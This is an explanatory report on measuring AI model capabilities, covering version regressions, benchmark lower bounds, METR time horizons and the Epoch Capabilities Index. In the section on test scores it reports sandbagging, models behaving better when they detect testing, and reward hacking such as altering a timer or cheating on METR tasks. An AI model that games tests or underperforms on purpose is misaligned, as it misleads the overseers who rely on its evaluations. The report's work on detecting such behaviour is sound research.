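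Comparisons can also go wrong when the two versions faced different tests. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 models on conversations in which another language model played a person in distress. One scale, from 1 to 10, measures whether a model holds back advice when the person only wants to be heard. An early draft reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.63 points lower than Opus 4.6 on this scale, but the two models had only four scenarios in common. When Huang and colleagues ran both on the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 points higher, with an uncertainty range that included no change.

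OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 on the same scale, even when the two were compared on the same scenarios. Across the 26 scenarios they shared, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 3.17. The average over all nine scales fell by only 0.32, so an overall score would have hidden most of the decline. In one scenario, a shop owner told the model that he didn't need a "huddle script", and GPT-5 gave him a bulleted list of things to do. GPT-5's decline was the only drop of more than one point among the 26 updates that Huang and colleagues compared, so large losses on this scale look like the exception.

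Even in a matched test of AI models, differences in the software that runs them can affect the results. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) was meant to compare Opus 4.7 with its predecessors, but the new model required a newer release of the coding software, which used a different reasoning mode by default. The study reports the difference in behavior but does not attribute it to the model alone. Customers face the same problem because a new model often comes with new software and defaults.

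### Why a new version loses things

Training changes the same weights that hold a model's existing skills. If the new training data doesn't require an old skill, nothing in the process preserves that skill and it can fade, which researchers call forgetting. This matters most when a developer builds the new version by further training the old one. A version trained from scratch starts with no skills to lose, but it may never learn something that its predecessor happened to learn.

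Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in nearly 30 cases where developers had trained an existing model further, for instance to follow instructions or to reason at length. After the correction for luck, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Models trained to follow instructions forgot most on questions about culture and general knowledge, and improved at math. Larger models generally forgot less. Earlier laboratory studies had often found severe forgetting, and Harmon and colleagues suggest that the training methods developers actually use avoid much of it.

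Some of the apparent forgetting may only be a change in how models answer. Harmon and colleagues read the errors of models specialized for programming and found that a model might answer a question about a US president and then continue into computer code, which made the answer hard to extract. The knowledge was still there, and showing the model a few worked examples helped to retrieve it.

Developers also want several things at once, and improving one can make another worse. Harmon and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that training a model on human preferences makes it forget some of its other skills, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March 2023 and only 5% in June, a drop OpenAI probably intended. Over the same months, its response rate on the opinion survey fell from 98% to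 22%. Moonshot also made a trade-off of this kind, deliberately, when it weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit-writing before publishing the weights.

GPT-5's tendency to give advice may have a similar origin. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that OpenAI's training rewarded helpfulness too strongly. When they added an instruction to listen and not advise unless asked, GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. The gain was about half as large when scored by two judge models from other companies or families, but still clearly above zero. So GPT-5 could do what GPT-4.1 did, and the successor claim holds here if both models get the best instructions. A counseling service that upgraded without changing its prompt would still have had a worse product.

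This suggests that losses very often occur because people fit their prompts to the old model. Yu and colleagues found that the move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, so damaging with the short grading prompt, slightly improved accuracy with a prompt that breaks the job into a fixed list of questions. They also had a Gemini model sort the reasons for the losses between Gemini versions. With the list of questions, 18% of the losses came from answers with sound written reasoning but a final grade that contradicted it. Nobody rewrote the prompts for each new version, so it isn't clear how many of the losses a better prompt would have recovered.

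New abilities can also damage old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips in image classification, where a new model mislabels a picture the old one labeled correctly, are most likely when developers add new categories. The added categories give the new model more wrong labels to choose from.

In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) found a similar loss in language models that had been trained to process images. They removed the vision parts from several such models and tested the remaining language models on 541 text-only prompts with exact rules, such as a minimum length or a required phrase. The original text model, Qwen2.5, passed 390 of them. Its vision version failed 91 of those 390, a negative flip rate of 23%, and passed 39 that the original had failed. When told to answer "My answer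 is maybe", a model might write only "My answer". Factual knowledge declined much less.

More training alone doesn't explain this. Another descendant of the same Qwen model, trained further on text only, scored exactly as well as the original on the test. Choi and colleagues trace the damage to the attention sink, a position near the start of the text where a model puts attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Vision training can disturb the sink, and they think this makes the model less reliable at tracking exact words. The strength of the sink in the original text model predicted almost perfectly how six vision models ranked by how much they lost. A result from six models is suggestive at best, but if the pattern holds, a developer could use it to pick a more robust starting model before spending money on training. In their tests, blending the old weights back in afterwards did not repair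 the damage.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Many of these difficulties first came to public attention in the summer of 2023, when users complained that GPT-4 had become worse. Chen and colleagues, at Stanford and Berkeley, released a paper that seemed to prove them right. They asked the March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

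Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would get a perfect score by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They found that the March version nearly always guessed prime and the June version nearly always guessed composite. They interpreted the drop in score as a change in the model's default guess, and saw no evidence in the original paper that the model had lost capability.

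Chen and colleagues then revised the test so that half of the 1,000 numbers were composite. Accuracy still fell, but by less, from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June version called almost 99% of the numbers composite, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had said. The March version, however, did more than guess. When asked to think step by step, it wrote out trial divisions, and most of those that Chen and colleagues checked by hand were sound. Without that instruction, it scored only 60%. The June version usually responded to the same instruction with just "No", and its average reply was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March.

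The evidence on code supported Narayanan and Kapoor more strongly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the testing site could not read. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version passed 70% of the problems, while the March version still passed 52%. The June version was better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. Any company that fed the output straight into other software would have noticed only the decline.

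Both sides had a point, and they were partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor asked what the model could do with a suitable prompt, and concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to draw on the same abilities. Chen and colleagues asked what happened to users who kept their prompts the same. A prompt that got the June version to write out its steps might have restored the March score on the prime numbers, but the revised paper doesn't include one, so Narayanan and Kapoor's question remains unsettled for that task.

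### Sending some questions to the old model

A developer can try to prevent flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes the main approaches, which include training the new model partly to imitate the old one and training it under a limit on the negative flip rate. Customers can't do this to a model they rent, but they can keep the old model alongside the new one and choose between them for each question.

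In the 1,000-question example, a perfect chooser would send exactly the 40 lost questions to the old model and raise the score from 860 to 900. Sending 100 questions at random would lower the score, because they would include about 4 losses, which the old model would get right, and about 10 gains, which it would get wrong. To help at all, the chooser must send losses to the old model at more than two and a half times the rate at which it sends gains.

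Sheng and Lu tried this with three of their updates, sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model. On the code benchmark HumanEval, the method repaired 29% of Gemma's flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems out of 164. For Llama on the other code benchmark, it repaired 31% of the flips but undid an equal number of gains, leaving accuracy unchanged. For Qwen on school math, accuracy fell by 0.3 points. They picked the warning signals after seeing the results, so a real system would probably do worse. Some of the signals require access to a model's internal workings, which companies don't provide for closed models.

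Choosing a model by type of task is cruder but more dependable. A firm can save a few hundred of its own past tasks with known good answers, run both models on them several times, and keep using the old model for any type of task where it does clearly better. It should first try rewriting the prompt for the new model, which may be enough. This works only while the old model remains available, and a customer can guarantee that only if the model has open weights.

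## Is a test score a safe minimum for what a model can do?

A planner who treats an ability as a lower bound usually starts from a test score. If a model answers 60% of the questions on a contract-law test correctly, the planner assumes it will do at least that well on similar questions at work. This assumption is safe if the score understates the model's ability, though the planner may then underuse the model. If the score overstates the model's ability, the plan can fail. Even when the score is accurate, the model may do worse in an office, where the work is less tidy than the test.

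### Why a score can be too low

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to get a model's best performance. METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step) and fixes failures that have little to do with ability. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens, because a model that runs out halfway through a task scores zero, the same as one that never understood the task.

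Small changes in elicitation can have large effects. In the 2026 counseling tests by Huang and colleagues, adding a single instruction raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points. OpenAI found that two settings outside the prompt improved GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, with no change to the model's weights. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long session so that the model can continue working.

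However, better tools do not always help. Claude Opus 5 did about as well with a year-old release of its coding software as with the current one. So a tester can't assume that every model with a low score would score much higher with better tools.

A test can also run out of hard items. A model that barely managed the hardest of 100 questions gets the same perfect score as one that could have answered far harder ones. This problem has affected METR's measurements of time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed with a stated probability. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. METR then expanded the set, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the new version as nearly saturated.

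Some models may hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the same report, AI systems can typically tell when someone is testing them, and they behave better when they notice. This mainly distorts tests of propensity, by making the model look better behaved than it is. But METR warns that capable models may also hold back on other tests, and it has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch deliberate underperformance. If a model holds back, its score is still a valid minimum for its ability but a poor guide to its maximum.

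### Why a score can be too high

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions, but has memorized the answers to 20 of the 100 on a test. It gets those 20 right and 60% of the other 80, for a score of 68%, which is 8 points higher than it would get on new questions. Contamination also complicates comparisons between model versions, because a public test has had more time to leak into the newer model's training data. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests an open-weight model on them, it uses only hosting companies that can run the model without retaining the data.

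In reward hacking, a model gets a good score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to speed up a program might alter the timer instead. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such cases, and several people then review the suspicious runs.

Scoring rules can greatly change the result. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. The longer figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its test. The sensible minimum is 11.3 hours, which may be somewhat low because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible.

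Scores also look too high when someone collects many results and reports only the best. Imagine twenty models that each have a true accuracy of 60%. Each answers 100 questions, and chance affects each model's score independently. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from the true accuracy, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the middle, so the top score averages

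$$60 + 1.87 \times 4.9 \approx 69.$$

The winning model is no better than the other nineteen and would average 60 on new sets of questions. A later model with a true accuracy of 65% would be better, but it would score below the record of 69 about three times in four. Anyone watching only the record would usually think that progress had stopped or reversed.

The same thing happens when a tester tries twenty equally good prompts on one model and reports the highest score. This is a risk of careless elicitation and a reason to use practice tasks to choose the prompt, as METR does with its scaffolds.

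Subtracting a margin from such a score gives a safer minimum. For a model picked in advance, a margin of about 8 points gives a figure that the true accuracy will exceed about 19 times in 20. For the best of twenty models, the margin has to be about 14 points. Real models take the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so the top score is usually less inflated than that margin implies. Longer tests also reduce the inflation. If each model answered 1,000 questions, the top score of the twenty would average about 63.

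### How reliable is a model that succeeded once?

Many jobs consist of several steps, all of which have to go right. If a model succeeds at each of ten steps 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing the job is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

A demonstration of the whole job would therefore succeed more often than not, but a business that relied on the model would see it fail at four jobs in every ten. To finish 99% of the jobs, the model would need a success rate of about 99.9% at each step.

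This calculation underestimates models that notice their own mistakes. If the model caught and repaired half of its mistakes, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the whole job about 78% of the time. A model can therefore gain as much from checking its own work as from getting better at each step.

Showing that a model is reliable takes many trials. METR runs each task six times, but a model with a true success rate of 61% on a task will pass all six runs about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 99%, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row.

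*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines the horizon for any chosen success rate, so METR could in principle publish one for 99%, but it reports horizons for 50% and 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result badly. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That is plausible, but a hospital or a bank can't use it to work out how long a task it can safely delegate today.

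Reliability matters more when results take more effort to check. A model that succeeds on one try in five will produce at least one success in ten independent tries about 89% of the time. If a computer can check a proof automatically, the failed attempts matter little. But if a lawyer has to read all ten drafts of a contract, the model may save no time.

Retries also help less when failures are not independent. GPT-5 failed all six runs on some of METR's tasks, and ten more attempts at those tasks would probably have helped little.

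### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

In a randomized trial, METR found that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers, even though the length of the tasks models could complete on its benchmarks was growing quickly. One possible explanation was that some work scored as finished on the benchmarks would still have needed fixes from a developer.

METR (2025) examined this question using 18 real issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large software projects. Human maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to resolve each one, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR chose issues for which the original programmer had written automated tests. It gave the AI agents a working copy of each project from before the human fix, to give them a fair chance of finishing on their own. The agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as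 a whole than when it relied on the automated scores.

Eighteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since each one is worth more than five percentage points. But METR later found a similar problem on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which automated tests grade fixes to real software projects. In a March 2026 note, METR concluded that many of the code changes that passed the tests would not be merged into the projects' main code.

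Automated tests check a program's behavior only in the cases someone wrote tests for. Maintainers, who have to work with the code for years, may reject a correct fix because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or duplicates other code in the project. A pass rate is therefore a reasonable minimum for how often a model writes code that passes tests, but too high a minimum for how often it writes code that a project will accept. Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so a comparison that assumes they would accept every human contribution overstates the model's disadvantage.

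Rejected code can still save time, because finishing a flawed fix may be quicker than starting from scratch. METR's follow-up trial suggested that more recent models speed developers up materially. METR no longer considers that kind of trial reliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or left out tasks when they expected AI to speed up the work. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data showed.

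### What agents finish inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published estimated success rates for tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents as part of their normal work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November estimates. A task counts as a success if the agent finished it without human intervention, and task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have needed.

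| Work given to agents | Period in 2026 | Finished without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

The last two rows show that an average can be a poor guide to a particular job. An agent that monitors training runs succeeds about three times as often as one that writes the code for running a model and delivering its answers to users. A manager who took 46% as the minimum for every job would be far too cautious about the monitoring and far too optimistic about the code.

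*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports this result as a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the running of trained models. But the agents were working alone, and a person could presumably have steered some of the failed attempts to success.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would therefore have cut the success rate for those tasks by more than half. The unaided rate is a cautious minimum for a company whose staff can help the model.

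In that report, OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether each session succeeded, and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If most of those sessions were failures, the reported success rates were too high, and if most were successes, the rates were too low. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable.

Researchers also choose what to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise since March. These choices could also lower the rate, because people tend to give harder work to an assistant who has done well. The rates describe only the tasks that researchers thought worth delegating, which may be easier for agents than the rest of their work.

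The researchers find the agents useful anyway. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months. Interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

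The October figures allow a rough estimate of its size. On METR's curve, the odds of success on a task of length $t$ are $(h/t)^{\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. If tasks in the two bands typically take three and six hours, the odds are 0.85 at three hours and 0.54 at six, so the slope $\beta$ is about 0.66 and the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon on METR's tasks is 11.3 hours, nearly five times as long, although that model was older than the ones OpenAI's staff were using by October.

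At 80% success, the same curve gives a horizon of only about 17 minutes. This estimate extrapolates a long way from two points, and a different curve could give a very different answer. The slope is shallow: the agents finish some long tasks but also fail a fair number of short ones, so requiring high reliability shortens the horizon drastically.

### Naam's critique of the benchmark charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that horizons based on benchmarks far exceed what AI can do in real research. For real research, Naam uses the OpenAI data and similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For benchmarks, Naam converts scores on Epoch AI's general index into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the same models' horizons inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as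 those inside Google. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, gives horizons more than 110 times as long as those at either company.

Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1. That is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The OpenAI figure is not far from the 17 minutes that the two published task bands suggest, so Naam's low estimate of performance on real work looks reasonable.

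Naam's explanation is that researchers build benchmarks from tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. That favors clear, self-contained problems, while real work is messy even in computer science. METR largely agrees. It calls its tasks much cleaner than most paid work, and it found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks.

However, some of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR's human testers are skilled but new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, a task it rates at 30 minutes could take METR's testers two hours, which would account for a factor of four. METR's horizons would then be less wrong than Naam's ratios suggest, though the agents would be no better at OpenAI's work.

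One of the three objections Naam considers is that Epoch AI's index may not be the ideal measure. The index combines many benchmarks, and converting its scores to METR's time horizons adds to any error already in those horizons. The objection is strongest against the 26.7-hour figure, because METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. The ratios of 33 and 41 are better evidence because they compare the same models on both sides. If 12 minutes is the right figure for those models inside OpenAI, a ratio of 33 puts their benchmark horizon between six and seven hours, within the range METR considers reliable.

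Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparably detailed figures, which Naam urges it to do. According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. But as The Rundown AI explains, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The 26% figure therefore can't be converted into a horizon for unaided work. METR has examined Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is far ahead.

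The objection about impossible tasks could matter most. METR sets the length of most of its tasks from people's successful attempts, so those tasks are known to be possible. In real work, a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to use a system it has no permission to enter. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks, since $0.80/0.85 \approx 0.94$. With a slope of 1 in METR's curve, that makes the 80% horizon four times shorter for an agent of the same ability. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length.

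Impossible tasks would have much less effect at 50% success, where the gap already looks smaller. If 15% of tasks were impossible and the slope stayed the same, the 50% horizon would shrink by only about 30%. So the ratio of 33 probably exaggerates how inaccurately the benchmarks measure the models' skill, though the size of the exaggeration is hard to estimate without knowing how many tasks were impossible.

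The cause of the failures matters less to someone deciding what to delegate. An agent that spends an afternoon on an impossible request still delivers nothing, and the person who made the request may not find out until they check. For work like OpenAI's, success rates on real tasks are therefore a safer minimum than a benchmark horizon.

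## Why do gains in some tasks fail to carry over to others?

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 79% of their monitoring jobs without help, but only 25% of their jobs writing code to serve models. Gaps like this would be easy to plan around if tasks had the same order of difficulty for every model, so that any model that could do one task could also do every easier one. A single score would then give a minimum for every task, and we could tell from scores alone that a higher-scoring successor could still do everything its predecessor could.

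Newer model versions sometimes fail tasks that older versions got right. Noise and lucky guesses explain only some of these negative flips, so models don't form a strict ranking in which each one can do everything the ones below it can. An approximate ranking would still be useful, and benchmark results fit one surprisingly well.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which METR adapted for its time horizons, replaces the strict ladder with probabilities. The chance that model $m$ solves item $i$ is

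$$P(m \text{ solves } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With $a_i$ at 1, a model two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance, and a model two units below has a 12% chance.

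A statistician estimates the models' abilities and the items' difficulties from a table of which models solved which items, choosing the values that fit the table best. An item that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so the statistician can choose any zero point and units for the scale.

If $a_i$ is the same for every item, statisticians call the formula a Rasch model, and the items have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. If $a_i$ varies, the order can differ between AI models. For example, two items could both have difficulty 0, with $a_i$ at 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. An AI model with an ability of 1 solves the first item 88% of the time and the second 62% of the time. An AI model with an ability of −1 solves them 12% and 38% of the time, so the first item is harder for it.

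The difficulty $b_i$ measures how hard a task is for AI, so a task that any child can do gets a high difficulty if most models fail it. Results could therefore fit a single difficulty scale perfectly even if the order of tasks on it made no sense to people. A planner who guessed that order from human experience would then often be wrong.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index from Epoch AI that has served to compare models in earlier sections applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark is

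$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Capability $C_m$ corresponds to $\theta_m$ in the earlier formula, difficulty $D_b$ to $b_i$, and slope $\alpha_b$ to $a_i$. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula can work with these gaps because two models scored on different benchmarks can be compared through other models scored on both.

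On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts that they would score 27%, 50% and 75%, respectively.

Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The index now uses a Bayesian model, which works with a range of plausible values for each quantity. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

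The index is better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that the gaps between its scores depend on modeling assumptions, much as a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as one from 85 to 100. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their field.

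Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for some subjects. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scores keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate a model's capability only from benchmarks in one subject. A math score of 170 means a model does as well on math as would be expected of a model with a general score of 170.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got that score, as Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Its general score on Epoch AI's index was 166 at the time, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But on software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, so which model was better depended on the task. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, Fable's three-point lead in software engineering corresponds to a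 time horizon about 1.5 times as long.

### How much one number explains

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

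Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models' benchmark scores differ beyond general capability. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating software and carrying out long tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced math. The top five were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining sums captured so little variation that they could be noise.

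In a newer study, *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an even stronger general factor. The study analyzed 96 configurations, each a single model at one setting for how long it reasons, on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or office tasks with software tools. This factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

Much of this agreement may only reflect the passage of time. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, new models could beat old ones at everything because developers worked separately on each skill. Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a rise of about 5 points to a fall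 of about 33. It is therefore unclear how much of the general factor is due to the passage of time.

Zhu also tested whether one number was enough to predict a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For the four work-related benchmarks, a model's average score on other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result.

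The choice of benchmarks affects all these percentages. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, points out that once the top models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can't show which of them is better at the skill it tests. Any remaining differences between them can only show up on other benchmarks.

Epoch AI calls the two explanations for a strong general factor "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the skills are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models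 did not become exceptional at advanced math as a side effect.

The minimum performance a planner can assume depends on which explanation is right. If the general factor is deep, a high average score is good evidence of how a model will do on a task that nobody has tested. If it is contingent, the average is weak evidence unless some developer had a reason to train for that task.

### Tasks that are out of order

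Even a model with a high general score fails some tasks that look no harder than the ones it solves. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. All six of its runs succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, and all six failed on another third. If it had an even chance on every run of every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of the tasks ($2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.03$). For most of these tasks, the outcome depended on something about the task other than its length.

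The thirds show that human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI. They don't by themselves rule out a single order of difficulty for all models, since the tasks that GPT-5 always failed might also be the hardest for other models. Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption more directly by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

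Allowing for that stretch changed the horizons of six systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases by more than METR's margin of error. A system with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task. Yet Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of general ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

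Nguyen and Fithian also found signs that a single ability for each AI and a single difficulty for each task do not fully describe how a particular AI does on a particular task. A model based on how long tasks take humans, which treated all runs as independent, predicted that repeated runs of one system on one task would all agree about 60% of the time. They agreed 83% of the time. Part of the gap arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian still added a term for the similarity between runs to capture what ability and difficulty miss.

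In some other fields, the time a task takes humans is a worse guide to whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR that found little relation between the two on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

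Older models were unreliable even on easy questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that questions people rated as easier were generally easier for models too. But the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, and the larger, more heavily trained ones often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had avoided the question.

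Models have since become far more capable, but the problem remains. OpenAI's October figures imply that agents with a 50% horizon of just over two hours failed about one in five 17-minute tasks, though some of those tasks may have been impossible.

Newer models can also score lower on one benchmark while improving on a similar one. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on three coding benchmarks. Astra scored higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench (56% vs. 37%) and on a test of questions about code (62% vs. 54%), but lower on DeepSWE (68% vs. 72%). The four-point drop may be partly noise, but if coding ability were a single scale, Astra should have scored higher on all three.

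### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. The name comes from an experiment with 758 management consultants, summarized in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Consultants who used a model did much better on tasks it could handle, but worse on a similarly difficult task it could not. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because users can't easily tell where it is reliable.

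Jaggedness is a comparison with people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, propose measuring it by the number of standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average on each task:

$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of human scores. The limit $C$, for example 3, keeps one extreme result from dominating. The full set of $z_i$ is the model's jaggedness profile, and its standard deviation is the jaggedness index:

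$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}.$$

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two versions of Google's Gemini on a math competition and a set of visual puzzles:

| | Math (AIME 2025) | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model improved more on its weaker task, so its performance became more even. Two tasks are too few to show a trend, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as a worked example.

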